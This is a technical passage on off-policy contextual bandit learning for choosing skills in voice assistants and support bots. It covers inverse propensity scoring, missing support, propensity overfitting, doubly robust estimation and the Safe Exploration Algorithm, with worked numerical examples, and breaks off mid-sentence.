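# Off-policy contextual bandits for choosing actions in live dialogue systems, and the risks of unconstrained exploration

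## Choosing a skill as a contextual bandit problem

A contextual bandit is a learning problem in which a system sees a context, takes one action and observes the reward of that action only. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of machines learns what one of them pays only by playing it. Similarly, a voice assistant or customer-support bot must choose an application, an answer or a language model to handle each request, and it gets evidence only about the option it chose. Microsoft, Amazon and the American cable company Comcast have built parts of their dialogue systems as contextual bandits. They log what the system did and how satisfied the user seemed, then train the next version from the logs. Researchers call this off-policy learning, because the data come from a different policy, or decision rule, than the one being trained.

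The approach saves a lot of human labour, but live users suffer from its mistakes. Kachuee and Lee (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems*, warn that errors in off-policy learning can abruptly change an assistant's behaviour and break things that used to work. The company then loses users' trust and, in a domain such as shopping, revenue.

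### From a spoken request to a reply

Suppose someone says "play Despicable Me" to a smart speaker with a screen. Kachuee, Nam and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable and Robust Self-Learning for Skill Routing in Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems*, describe a pipeline that handles such a request in four stages. First, speech recognition turns the sound into text and attaches a confidence score. Language understanding then turns the text into a ranked set of interpretations, each with a domain (music), an intent (play music) and slots, which are the details that complete the intent (album name: Despicable Me). *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2020) uses this phrase as an example, with the album as its meaning. Despicable Me is also a film, so a video interpretation is plausible too.

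The third stage is skill routing. A skill is an application inside the assistant that can handle certain requests, such as those for music, shopping or weather. The router chooses which skill will serve the user and which interpretation of the request it will use. The skill then carries out the request and produces the reply.

Routing needs its own stage because understanding a sentence does not determine which application should act on it. Li, Park and colleagues (2021) explain in *Neural Model Robustness for Skill Routing in Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems* that in some assistants thousands of skills share one catalogue of intents. Several skills may subscribe to the same intent, and some subscribe only under certain conditions, such as when the device has a screen. For each request, a separate module lists the currently possible pairs of interpretation and skill, and the router ranks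 them. In their ordinary traffic, the list averages between five and six pairs. Different internal teams and outside developers own the skills and can change their subscriptions after the router is trained.

This stage closely fits the form of a contextual bandit problem. The context is everything available to the router before it chooses: the transcript, the recogniser's confidence, the interpretations, and the device's type and status. An action is a pair of one interpretation and one skill. The reward is a number for how satisfied the user seemed afterwards, in the simplest case 1 for satisfied and 0 for dissatisfied. A policy assigns a probability to each available action in each context, and that probability is the action's propensity under the policy. If the router sends "play Despicable Me" to music 90% of the time and to video 10% of the time, the propensity of video in that context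 is 0.1.

A contextual bandit differs from both supervised learning and full reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, each training example includes the right answer, whereas a bandit's log records only the action taken and its result, so nobody can know how the user would have responded to a different action. In full reinforcement learning, a system takes a series of actions and has to work out which of them earned a reward that arrives at the end, a difficulty known as credit assignment. A contextual bandit avoids this difficulty because it takes only a single step. In *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot*, Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues (2019) explain that their team at Microsoft eventually wanted one learning agent to run whole conversations, but began with isolated decisions because the full agent would have needed far more data and engineering.

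Treating the choice of skill as a contextual bandit problem makes the reward noisy. A long conversation can follow the bot's choice before the customer reports whether the problem is solved. *Contextual Bandit Applications in a Customer Support Bot* (Sajeev, Huang and colleagues, 2021) treats everything in between as part of the environment, so a good choice can earn a bad reward because something failed later.

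Amazon has since rebuilt Alexa around language models, but the new system still has to choose a handler for each request. When Amazon introduced Alexa+ in February 2025, it described models that call outside services and a routing system that matches each request to a suitable model. In a talk that Kazuya published as an automatic transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, the Alexa engineer Luu Tran said the language model's first task is to pick the right "expert", such as reminders or the calendar. He thought this was probably the most important and difficult step, because a mistake there is so hard to recover from.

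"Skill routing" now also means retrieving a skill for a language-model agent. *SkillRouter* (2026) studies this with a pool of about 80,000 skills and 75 test queries. *The Router Within* (2026) presents GAVEL, a method that uses the agent's own language model to choose the skill, so adding a skill takes one pass through the model and no training. Both approaches match a task to what a skill contains, whereas the bandit work starts from users' reactions.

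### Rules, labels, imitation and rephrased requests

The first routers used hand-written rules. Engineers could attach a rule to a recording, a phrase in the transcript or an interpretation, and the result was predictable. But people word the same request in many ways, and every new skill competes with existing ones for the same phrases. Rules also become outdated. In an example from Sajeev and colleagues, a new operating system comes out, customers start asking about its bugs and editors write new articles, but a fixed rule keeps recommending the old ones. They add that most of the rules in Microsoft's bot had no business purpose and only recorded what developers had assumed without data.

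Human labels are the obvious replacement. An annotator reads a logged request and marks the skill that should have handled it. This is slow and expensive in a system with tens of thousands of outside skills. More fundamentally, Park, Yuan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Large-scale Hybrid Approach for Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Agents* that annotators cannot fully see the user's goal and have to guess. Kachuee and Lee also note that more than one skill can often serve a request. If an annotator has to choose between two good music services, for example, the label records the annotator's preference.

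A company that already routes requests with rules can get free labels by training a model to imitate those rules, in the hope that the model will also handle wordings the rules miss. Amazon's later papers cite Li and colleagues for this approach, although that paper does not state where its labels came from. Li and colleagues studied what happens when the list of candidate skills changes after training. They trained 12 versions of a router, half on 10.4 million ordinary requests and half on an augmented copy of the same data. The baseline version was more than 90% accurate on ordinary traffic, but its accuracy fell by 40.72 percentage points on traffic that emulated changed subscriptions.

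Randomly inserting two candidates lowered the baseline's accuracy by 29.32 points, and inserting ten lowered it by 56.74, while removing candidates made the task slightly easier. Adding three random skills for each interpretation to the training lists fixed the problem. The same network then scored 1.59 points above the baseline's original accuracy, even on the changed traffic.

This procedure reduces fragility impressively but does little to improve the choice of skill. Accuracy here means agreement with the existing label, and training treats every inserted skill as a wrong answer, so the network learns to ignore new skills. The procedure therefore cannot reveal when a new skill would serve users better.

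Relabelling takes its corrections from users. *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020, led by a different Park) uses the fact that people often rephrase after a bad answer. In one of its examples, a user asks for the weather at Mission Beach, hears about missions near Long Beach, then asks for the weather in San Diego and gets it. If the second attempt succeeds, the method treats the interpretation of that attempt as correct for the first one too. One model picks out failures that better language understanding could plausibly repair, and a second assigns each a new interpretation.

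The team used more than 300,000 corrected examples, just over 3% of the training data. By design, the new system agreed with the old one more than 99% of the time. Annotators compared the two on 2,000 requests where they differed, and found the new interpretation better in 367 cases and worse in 196, with most of the rest tied. The team also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to randomly chosen users while the rest kept the old one. On requests whose interpretation changed, the share of failures fell from 72.9% to 42.2%.

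Those are good results, but there was still more than one loss for every two wins. The work also corrected language understanding, and it mentions skill routing only as a possible extension. The main limit is coverage. Ponnusamy and colleagues describe users who ask for "maj and dragons", a mishearing of the band Imagine Dragons: some repeat themselves more clearly, some give up, and some ask for pop music instead. Their system pools successful rephrasings from millions of customers and applies them to everyone, which helps those who give up, but only if someone else has found wording that works.

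### Measuring satisfaction

A bandit needs a reward for each logged action, and the simplest way to get one is to ask the user. Microsoft's bot asks customers whether its answer solved their problem. Alexa sometimes asked, "Did I answer your question?" Park and colleagues asked that question at a rate of 0.01% across 43 intents, to avoid annoying people, and still collected 1.3 million data points. Trained annotators agreed with users' yes-or-no replies 97.4% of the time.

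That figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because explicit feedback is skewed towards satisfied users. Users who interrupt the assistant or tell it to stop never hear the question, and they are the most likely to be unhappy.

Implicit feedback fills part of the gap. The relabelling paper by Park and colleagues lists the usual signs of trouble: the user cancels, talks over the reply, abandons the conversation, rephrases, or begins the next sentence with "no" or "I said". The assistant's own replies count as well, since "I don't know that one" is rarely what anyone wanted. Signs of success depend more on the skill. Thirty seconds of playback is a common one for music, and for navigation it might be a destination that stays unchanged for 15 seconds. (Usage varies: Ponnusamy and colleagues class an interruption as explicit feedback, because the user is deliberately correcting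 the system.)

Neither source covers every request, so companies train a model to predict satisfaction for the rest. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Efficient User Satisfaction Prediction in Conversational Agents* (Kachuee, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) uses about 891,000 Alexa sessions in which annotators rated one turn from 1 to 5, and counts a rating of 3 or more as satisfied. The model's input is the turn being scored and up to two turns on either side. The later turns matter a great deal. For example, the reply "Calling Chris" looks fine until the user says "stop" and asks for Christina.

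To reduce the number of labels needed, the team first trained the model on unlabelled sessions. They swapped requests or replies between sessions and had the model tell real exchanges from scrambled ones, then trained it further on the ratings. As labels were added, the gain from pretraining persisted most on skills absent from the labelled training data. On those skills, the pretrained model still did better than the one without pretraining when both had all the labels, which matters for an assistant that keeps gaining skills.

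A predicted reward is still only a proxy for user satisfaction. In one example, the assistant explains that it cannot call Liam's phone number, the user says thank you, and the turn counts as satisfying. The feedback study used the user's own answer if there was one, then a model trained on such answers if it was confident, and otherwise a model trained on annotators' ratings. This raised the share of dissatisfying turns that the system caught from 47% to 60%. A router trained on those rewards would have counted the other 40% as successes.

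### The case for the bandit

Because the system learns from a reward, nobody has to label the correct skill for each request. Annotators still rate the sessions used to train the satisfaction model, but they judge whether the user was satisfied, regardless of which skill responded. Their ratings therefore carry over to new skills, while routing labels cannot.

A new skill becomes another available action. Once the router has sent it some requests, the rewards show how well it performs, even if no user has ever rephrased a request. This approach also works when a request has no single right answer. Two music services that satisfy users equally well earn equal rewards, so neither has to count as a mistake.

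This approach appealed to Microsoft because it linked directly to the company's goal. Karampatziakis and colleagues had found it hard to translate the usual classifier measures, such as accuracy, into business results. They made the customer's answer to the survey question the main reward because it was close to what the company wanted to improve.

The last argument concerns speed. If every new model needs a long A/B test, a company can update its router only occasionally, even though skills and traffic change all the time. Kachuee and colleagues propose estimating a new policy's reward from existing logs (off-policy evaluation) and keeping A/B tests out of the routine update cycle. A company can then use one log to assess any number of candidate policies before exposing users to them. The weak point of this argument is that it is unclear how far to trust those estimates.

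The deployed systems learn in batches, whereas textbook bandits often update after every action. Microsoft updated its logging policy, the policy that collects the data, on a regular schedule such as once a day and kept it fixed between updates. For every decision the system recorded the context's features, the chosen action, the probability of that action and the reward.

Updating the policy in batches is practical because rewards arrive late. The satisfaction model depends on the turns that follow a reply, and a survey comes at the end of a conversation. Batches also leave time to inspect a new policy before release. Microsoft kept a dashboard of estimates for recent models, and Amazon set guard-rails, which are conditions a new policy must meet before deployment. But a bad policy that passes these checks stays in place until the next update, which Kachuee and colleagues name as one of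 the risks of aggressive exploration.

### Estimating a new policy from old logs

Off-policy evaluation estimates how satisfied the same users would have been under a policy that was not running. The logged rewards reflect the old policy's choices, so their plain average does not give this estimate. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) corrects for this by reweighting the rewards. *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning* (Agarwal and Kakade, 2019) traces the method to statistical work by Horvitz and Thompson in 1952.

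Write μ(a|x) for the logging policy's propensity for action a in context x, π(a|x) for the new policy's propensity, and v(x,a) for the average reward of that action in that context. The new policy's value in context x is

V(π) = Σₐ π(a|x) · v(x,a).

The log contains actions in the proportions μ, so the average logged reward is Σₐ μ(a|x) · v(x,a). Now multiply each logged reward by π(a|x)/μ(a|x), the importance weight. The average becomes

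Σₐ μ(a|x) · [π(a|x)/μ(a|x)] · v(x,a) = Σₐ π(a|x) · v(x,a) = V(π).

The old propensities cancel and the new policy's value remains. For a log of n requests, with contexts xᵢ, actions aᵢ and rewards rᵢ, the estimate is therefore

V̂(π) = (1/n) · Σᵢ [π(aᵢ|xᵢ)/μ(aᵢ|xᵢ)] · rᵢ.

It is unbiased, meaning right on average over many possible logs. The cancellation works only if the logging policy gave a probability above zero to every action the new policy might take, a condition called support. If the old router never sent "play Despicable Me" to video, no weighting can recover what users would have thought of that choice.

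In an example with 1,000 such requests, all in the same context, the logging policy picks music 90% of the time and video 10% of the time. The new policy would pick each half the time.

| Action | Logged propensity | Requests | Satisfied | New propensity | Importance weight | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.9 | 900 | 630 | 0.5 | 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.556 | 350 |
| Video | 0.1 | 100 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.5/0.1 = 5 | 400 |

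The weighted rewards add up to 750, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.75. A direct calculation agrees: 70% of music users and 80% of video users were satisfied, and 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.75. The old policy earned 710 satisfied users in 1,000, or 0.71, so the even split looks like an improvement. (The match is exact because the log happens to contain exactly 900 and 100 requests. With other counts the two figures would differ a little.)

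The example also shows why a company cannot just train a model to copy the successful choices in its log. The log holds 630 satisfied music users and 80 satisfied video users, so the model would favour music by almost eight to one, even though video is the better choice in this context. Video has fewer successes only because the old router rarely chose it.

Off-policy learning uses the same formula as a training objective and adjusts the policy's probabilities to maximize the estimated value. In the example, the policy with the highest estimate always chooses video, with an estimated value of 80 × 10/1,000 = 0.80. That estimate is based on 100 users, each with a weight of 10, so small chance differences in their responses can have a large effect on it.

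### Two meanings of exploration

In most writing on bandits, exploration means trying actions other than the one currently thought best. The router explores when it sends a tenth of its requests to video even though music is its first choice. Some users get what looks like the worse option, but the log then contains evidence about it. Without that randomness, IPS could not estimate how well video would do on those requests.

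Kachuee and Lee use "exploration" more broadly, to mean any change in behaviour that results from replacing the current policy with a new one, whether it comes from random choice or from a revised estimate of which skill is best. They are concerned with the user, who notices that a familiar request has stopped working and has no reason to care which of the two caused it.

Either sense of exploration can apply without the other. If Amazon redeployed the 90/10 router unchanged, the router would still make random choices, but there would be no exploration in the broad sense. If Amazon deployed the policy that always picks video, a limit on random choice would not prevent the change, because nothing would be random. Yet 90 of every 100 people who say "play Despicable Me" would get the film where they used to get the album.

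## How estimates from logged data go wrong

In the "play Despicable Me" example, the estimate of 0.80 for always choosing video rested on 100 requests where the logging policy chose video. Suppose instead that the policy chooses video only 1% of the time, and that a log of 1,000 requests contains ten where it did. Suppose also that video truly satisfies 60% of users and music satisfies 70%. The router should stay with music, but with only ten video requests in the log, the estimate for video can easily come out higher than the estimate for music.

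### Rare actions

To evaluate a policy that always picks video, IPS gives each logged video request a weight of 1/0.01 = 100. Each satisfied video user therefore adds 100/1,000 = 0.1 to the estimate. Six satisfied users out of ten give 0.6, which is correct. Eight give 0.8, and video then looks clearly better than music. The probability of eight or more is

45 × 0.6⁸ × 0.4² + 10 × 0.6⁹ × 0.4 + 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.17.

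So in about one such log in six, the estimated value of "always video" is at least 0.8. If the company trusts that estimate and deploys the policy, everyone who makes this request gets the worse option, and satisfaction falls from about 0.70 to 0.60.

IPS is still unbiased here, but the company has only one log. Agarwal and Kakade show what the spread between logs depends on. Write w for the importance weight, v for the average reward of an action in its context, and σ² for the variance of the reward around that average. Then

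Var(V̂) = (1/n) · ( E[w²·σ²] + Var[w·v] ),

with both terms taken over requests as the logging policy would handle them. The first term comes from chance in users' reactions. The second comes from chance in which contexts and actions end up in the log, since the router might pick video 6 times in 1,000 requests or 15 times. For "always video" the terms are 24 and about 36, so the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.24. For "always music" it is about 0.015. Reducing the noise from video users' reactions alone to 0.01 would take 2,400 video requests, and hence a log of about 240,000.

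### Why searching makes it worse

The 17% applies to a single policy chosen in advance, but training compares many policies and keeps the one with the highest estimate. Suppose there are ten rare skills, each with ten logged requests and a true satisfaction of 0.6. The chance that at least one has an estimated satisfaction of 0.8 or more is about 84%. With twenty skills, it is about 97%.

There are even more contextual policies to search over, because each can choose separately for each type of request. Suppose there are 100 types of request, each with a log like the one above, and a policy switches to video wherever at least eight of the ten video users were satisfied. It will switch for about 17 types. The average estimate for video in those types is 0.83, but average satisfaction after deployment will be 0.6.

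*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes how optimisation can exploit a reward model's errors even if the model is highly accurate on its training data. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two policies, in which the log covers the better one well and the worse one poorly. With 1,000 sampled individuals, the learning algorithm picks the worse policy 36.5% of the time.

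The usual protection is to evaluate the chosen policy on data that training did not use. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) attributes the traditional form of the curse to skipping this split. A fresh log removes the optimism, but estimates for rare actions remain noisy. If the new log also contains ten video requests, the chance of a misleading result is still 17%. The optimism returns if a company tries dozens of policies on the held-out log and keeps the best.

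### Effective sample size

A quick way to notice a thin estimate is to compute its effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that the weighted data are worth. For importance weights wᵢ it is

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ².

Under "always video", ten requests have a weight of 100 and the other 990 have a weight of 0. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 100,000, so the effective sample size is n_eff = 1,000²/100,000 = 10. An even split between music and video has an n_eff of about 40. In the earlier log, where video had a propensity of 10%, the same split had an n_eff of 360.

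*Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends this check, along with the statistician Art Owen's rule that an estimate should be rejected if n_eff is less than 1% of the log. The ten video requests are exactly 1% of 1,000, so the misleading estimate would pass. For a small log, the number of users seems a better guide than the percentage.

A log that covers every action evenly can still be too small to detect an improvement. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, studied push notifications at the online marketplace Thumbtack, where the system had chosen among five messages almost uniformly at random. A policy that picks one message for each user matches the logged choice only about a fifth of the time, so the noise in its estimated value is far larger than any plausible improvement. They warn that a carelessly computed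 confidence interval can make every candidate policy look significantly better when none is. They advise computing the interval from the percentiles of estimates on resampled copies of the log, and accepting that some improvements are too small to detect without a live test.

Effective sample size can also be high when the log covers little of what the new policy would do. Suppose the old router always picked music, and the new policy would pick video 99% of the time and music 1%. Every logged request then has the same weight, 0.01, so n_eff is 1,000, its maximum, even though the log contains no information about the video choices that make up 99% of the new policy's actions.

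### Missing actions

Video has no support in that log. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, worked out the resulting error in the IPS estimate:

bias = −E[ Σ π(a|x)·v(x,a) ], summing over the actions a that the logging policy never takes in context x.

IPS treats every unsupported action as having zero reward. If the new policy splits requests evenly between music (0.7) and video (0.6), and video is unsupported, the policy's true value is 0.65, but IPS gives 0.35 on average. More data from the same router only brings the estimate closer to 0.35.

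The danger depends on what an estimate of zero means. If the company records 1 for a satisfied user and 0 for a dissatisfied one, an untried skill looks as bad as possible, and training avoids it. This protects users from bad surprises but shuts out every new skill. If satisfied users are recorded as 0 and dissatisfied ones as −1, the untried skill looks perfect.

Sachdeva and colleagues illustrate the second case with a good policy worth −0.1 and a bad one worth −0.7. Suppose the bad policy takes unsupported actions 60% of the time and earns −1 for each, which accounts for −0.6 of its value. IPS leaves these actions out, so it estimates the bad policy's value at −0.1, the same as the good policy's. If the bad policy took unsupported actions any more often, training could select it over the good one, even with unlimited data.

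They compared three remedies:

- **Restricting actions** sets the probability of every unsupported action to zero and rescales the rest. The bias disappears, but the new policy can never pick an action that the old one never took in that context, however well it did in similar contexts. The system also has to run the old policy on every live request to find out what is allowed. After several rounds of updates, it has to run the whole series of old policies.
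- **Extrapolating rewards** fills each gap with a guess. The cautious version assumes the lowest possible reward, which is the same as plain IPS when that reward is 0. The other version uses a model's prediction, and its bias then depends on how wrong the model is about actions it has no data on.
- **Restricting policies** allows unsupported actions but limits their total probability. The logged weights are enough to estimate this total, because the average weight and the probability of unsupported actions add up to 1 in expectation. In the all-music log the average weight is 0.01, which correctly reveals that 99% of the new policy's choices have no support.

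To test these remedies, Sachdeva and colleagues turned ordinary datasets into bandit problems. The first used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. The image was the context, the predicted class was the action, and the reward was 1 for a correct prediction. The logging policy came from a briefly trained network that classified 57.4% of test images correctly. The researchers concentrated the policy's probabilities on the likelier classes by varying amounts and set every propensity below 0.01 to zero, which removed some actions and kept the weights of the others from becoming extreme. The second problem used credit-card records, with 20 features of each record as the context and eight others as the rewards for eight actions.

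Plain IPS got worse as more actions lost support, and shifting the rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] hurt it badly. Restricting actions also did poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best action. Restricting policies did well on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, it reached 88.4% accuracy with 43% of actions unsupported and 84.7% with 81% unsupported. On the credit-card data, its average reward fell from 0.793 with full support to 0.759 with 80% of actions unsupported, still above the logging policy's 0.71.

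Doubly robust estimation, which uses a reward model to extrapolate, also performed strongly on both datasets. But its accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers hid some input features from the reward model. This did not affect restricting policies, which uses no reward model, and the researchers recommend that method for practical use.

The results are impressive, but missing support is easier to handle in CIFAR-10 than in skill routing. A label with no support for one picture of a cat has support for many similar pictures, so the network can learn from those. A new skill has no support anywhere in the logs, so capping its probability limits the damage it can do but provides no evidence about whether users like it.

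Agarwal and Kakade point out that if the two policies systematically disagree on some fraction of contexts, in general no estimator can avoid a bias of about that size. The remaining option is to test live users' responses to the actions that are missing from the log. Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, propose doing this only for those actions and learning about all the others from the log.

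### Propensity overfitting

A similar failure can happen even if the logging policy gives every action a chance. Suppose a router has logged a few hundred different requests, each handled by one of many skills, and every user was dissatisfied, so every reward is −1. Now take a new policy that, for each logged request, picks any skill except the logged one. Its propensity for every logged action is 0, so every weight is 0 and the IPS estimate is

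(1/n) · Σᵢ 0 · (−1) = 0.

On this scale 0 is a perfect score. The policy gets it by choosing skills other than the ones logged, so nobody knows whether those skills would have worked any better.

In *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) named this problem "propensity overfitting". The model fits the logging policy's random choices, rather than chance patterns in the rewards as in ordinary overfitting.

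Their main example shows the opposite form. There are k contexts and k actions, and the logging policy picks uniformly at random. The right action earns 2 and any other earns 1. If every logged context is different, a policy can repeat the logged action in each one. Each importance weight is then k, so the estimate is at least k. With 100 actions, the copying policy appears to be worth 100 or more, although no action can earn more than 2. Subtracting 2 from every reward leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged, but the rewards become 0 and −1, and a policy that avoids the logged actions then gets the same estimate as the perfect policy, 0.

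The weights give this failure away too. With full support they should average about 1, but they average k for the copying policy and 0 for the avoiding one. Swaminathan and Joachims build this fact into the estimate by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

V̂_SN = Σᵢ wᵢ·rᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

This self-normalised estimate is a weighted average of logged rewards, so it always stays within their range. If every logged reward is −1, the estimate is −1 for any policy that gives at least one logged action a nonzero probability. If a policy gives them all zero probability, the estimate is 0/0, which is undefined. Adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to every estimate, so it doesn't change how the policies rank.

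They tested the change on four datasets in which each example can have several labels. The logging policy learned from 5% of the labelled examples. They then trained POEM, which uses the IPS estimate, and Norm-POEM, which uses the self-normalised estimate. Both penalise estimates with high variance. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per test example, over ten runs.

| Dataset | Possible labels | Logging policy | IPS | Self-normalised | Training on all labels |
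|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 6 | 1.511 | 1.200 | 1.045 | 0.657 |
| Yeast | 14 | 5.577 | 4.520 | 3.876 | 2.830 |
| TMC | 22 | 3.442 | 2.152 | 2.072 | 1.187 |
| LYRL | 4 | 1.459 | 0.914 | 0.799 | 0.222 |

The gains are consistent but moderate, partly because the researchers had chosen the scale that suited the IPS method. When they shifted the scale so that a policy scored better by avoiding the logged data, the IPS method's error on TMC rose from 2.152 to 17.305 out of 22, which is worse than random guessing, and its average weight was 0.000. The self-normalised method's error rose only from 2.072 to 2.079, but the method still needed the variance penalty. Without it, the error on TMC was 3.609, slightly worse than the logging policy's.

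Self-normalisation is hard to apply to neural networks because they train on small batches of data, while the denominator depends on the whole log. In *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke (2018) avoid this problem by subtracting a constant from every loss and training with ordinary IPS. They repeat this for several constants and keep the network with the best self-normalised estimate.

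In an experiment on CIFAR-10, the logging policy was wrong 49% of the time. Networks trained from its logs were wrong 13% of the time with the least data and 8.2% with the most, which matched a network trained on the correct labels. Plain IPS, which differed only in not subtracting a constant, produced a network worse than the logging policy, even though the constant should not have mattered.

The researchers also suggest discarding any network whose average weight is too far from 1, which in their experiment meant outside the range 0.974 to 1.026. This check takes little computation and works on any log with recorded propensities. On its own, it isn't enough to distinguish missing support from propensity overfitting, since both can pull the average weight below 1.

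### What the repairs cost

Weight clipping, the simplest way to reduce high variance, replaces every weight above some limit with the limit, so that no single request can dominate the estimate. Doubly robust estimation instead starts with a reward model's predictions and uses the log to correct them. The table shows these methods' estimates for "always video", whose true value is 0.60, from two possible logs of 1,000 requests. The clipping limit is 20, and the reward model predicts 0.65 for video.

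| Video requests in the log | IPS | Clipped IPS | Self-normalised | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, of which 8 satisfied | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 15, of which 9 satisfied | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.575 |

In the second log, the router happened to pick video more often than usual. Self-normalisation and doubly robust estimation both correct for this. Neither helps with the first log, where the number of video requests was exactly as expected but the users happened to be unusually easy to please.

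Clipping prevents the mistake in the first log but introduces a large bias. It cuts each weight from 100 to 20, which removes four-fifths of video's estimated value. Video would look terrible even if it satisfied every user, so the router would never learn to use it. The direction of the bias also depends on the reward scale. With 0 for satisfied and −1 for dissatisfied, the first log gives −0.20 under IPS and −0.04 after clipping, so clipping makes a rare action look better. Swaminathan and Joachims note that clipping makes the problem of shifted rewards worse.

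Practitioners usually set the limit by trial and error. Liu and colleagues derive it from a formula that balances the bias it adds against the variance it removes. When an action is too rare, their method drops the log-based correction and uses the reward model alone. In a study of whom to offer insurance products, they report higher expected profit than with the baseline methods. However, the formula is not especially cautious. When applied to the log with ten video requests, it keeps the full correction and therefore the lucky estimate of 0.80.

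Self-normalisation introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) measured the trade-off between bias and variance for systems that rank several items. In one setting with very high variance, self-normalising an IPS-type estimator raised its squared bias from 1.0 to 4.0 but cut its variance from 314 to 6.5. The benefit is much smaller when the weights are moderate. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) found in simulations that self-normalisation sometimes made no real difference or slightly increased the error.

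Self-normalisation is also unsafe when support is missing. For the router that only picked music, the policy that picks video 99% of the time gets a self-normalised estimate of 0.7, which is just the satisfaction of music users. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes how training can exploit this by moving probability away from the logged data, which shrinks the denominator and raises the estimate.

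Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, proved that a different correction is at least as accurate in large logs. It subtracts a baseline β from each reward before weighting and adds it back afterwards:

V̂_β = β + (1/n) · Σᵢ wᵢ·(rᵢ − β).

Self-normalisation behaves like this formula with β set to the new policy's own value, which is generally not the best choice. The best β is the covariance of w and w·r divided by the variance of w, and a company can estimate it from the log. Its advantage over self-normalisation can be large when the two policies differ a lot, but for an even split between music and video in the 1% log, it lowers the variance by only about 1%. Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalisation a convenient default for very small logs.

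Doubly robust estimation has a longer history in statistics, and *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) applied it to choosing and evaluating policies. With ṽ(x,a) for the reward model's prediction, the estimate is

V̂_DR = (1/n) · Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ)·ṽ(xᵢ,a) + wᵢ·(rᵢ − ṽ(xᵢ,aᵢ)) ].

The first part of the doubly robust estimate is the reward model's prediction for the new policy. The second part weights the model's errors on the logged actions, and these errors are usually smaller than the rewards. If the recorded propensities are correct and every action has support, the estimate is unbiased even if the model is poor. If the model is correct, its errors average out to zero, so wrong propensities do not bias the estimate.

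Suppose a bug logs the propensity for video as 0.01 when it is really 0.02. The IPS estimate of "always video" would then average 1.2, which is impossible for a satisfaction rate. The doubly robust estimate, using the model that predicts 0.65, would average 0.55.

This method requires training and maintaining a second model. Agarwal and Kakade advise training it on one half of the log and evaluating the policy on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the results, so that neither evaluation uses rewards the model was trained on. For unsupported actions, the log contains no rewards that could correct the model's errors, so the estimate depends entirely on the model.

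Doubly robust estimation also does not remove the noise in users' reactions. In the 1% log, even a perfect reward model would only reduce the standard deviation for "always video" from 0.24 to about 0.15, because the evidence still comes from about ten people. To avoid deploying a policy just because those ten people happened to react well, a company has to account for that uncertainty in its decision, for example by requiring a cautious lower bound on the new policy's value to exceed the current policy's value.

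## Deploying a new policy only when it is provably no worse

A company can apply this rule by estimating a range of plausible values for each policy and comparing the two ranges. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) builds this comparison into a learning procedure called the Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA). SEA assumes that the production system is safe to run and learns a second policy from that system's log. It switches to the second policy only when that policy's lowest plausible value is at least as high as the current policy's highest plausible value.

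### The Safe Exploration Algorithm

SEA starts with the production system in charge and a second policy that is a copy of it. It then repeats four steps for each request:

1. The deployed policy chooses an action, and the system logs the context, action, propensity and reward.
2. The learner makes a small change to the second policy's parameters that raises its IPS estimate.
3. SEA uses the whole log to compute a lower confidence bound for the second policy and an upper confidence bound for the deployed one.
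4. If the lower bound is at least as high as the upper bound, the second policy takes over. Otherwise users notice nothing.

After a switch, the log starts to fill with actions that the old policy rarely took, so SEA can learn about them.

Both bounds come from an empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the variance in the log. Write s² for the variance of the weighted rewards wᵢ·rᵢ and b for the largest value a weighted reward can take. Each bound lies this far from the IPS estimate:

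h = √(2·s²·ln(2/δ)/n) + 7·b·ln(2/δ) / (3·(n − 1)).

Jagerman and colleagues set δ to 0.05, so each range contains the true value with a probability of at least 95%.

In the misleading log of 1,000 requests, eight of the ten video users happened to be satisfied. The estimate for "always video" is therefore 0.80, but h is about 1.63, so the lower bound is −0.83. Because this is below the current policy's upper bound of about 0.75, SEA keeps the current policy. That is the right decision, but the bound gives no information about video, since a satisfaction rate can't be negative anyway.

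The same caution delays real improvements. Suppose video truly satisfies 80% of users and music 70%. With video at 1% of the traffic, SEA would typically need about 83,000 logged requests before switching to video. Choosing video for all of those requests would have satisfied about 8,200 more users.

Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler bound, uses only the range of the weighted rewards. To estimate a policy's reward to within ε, it requires

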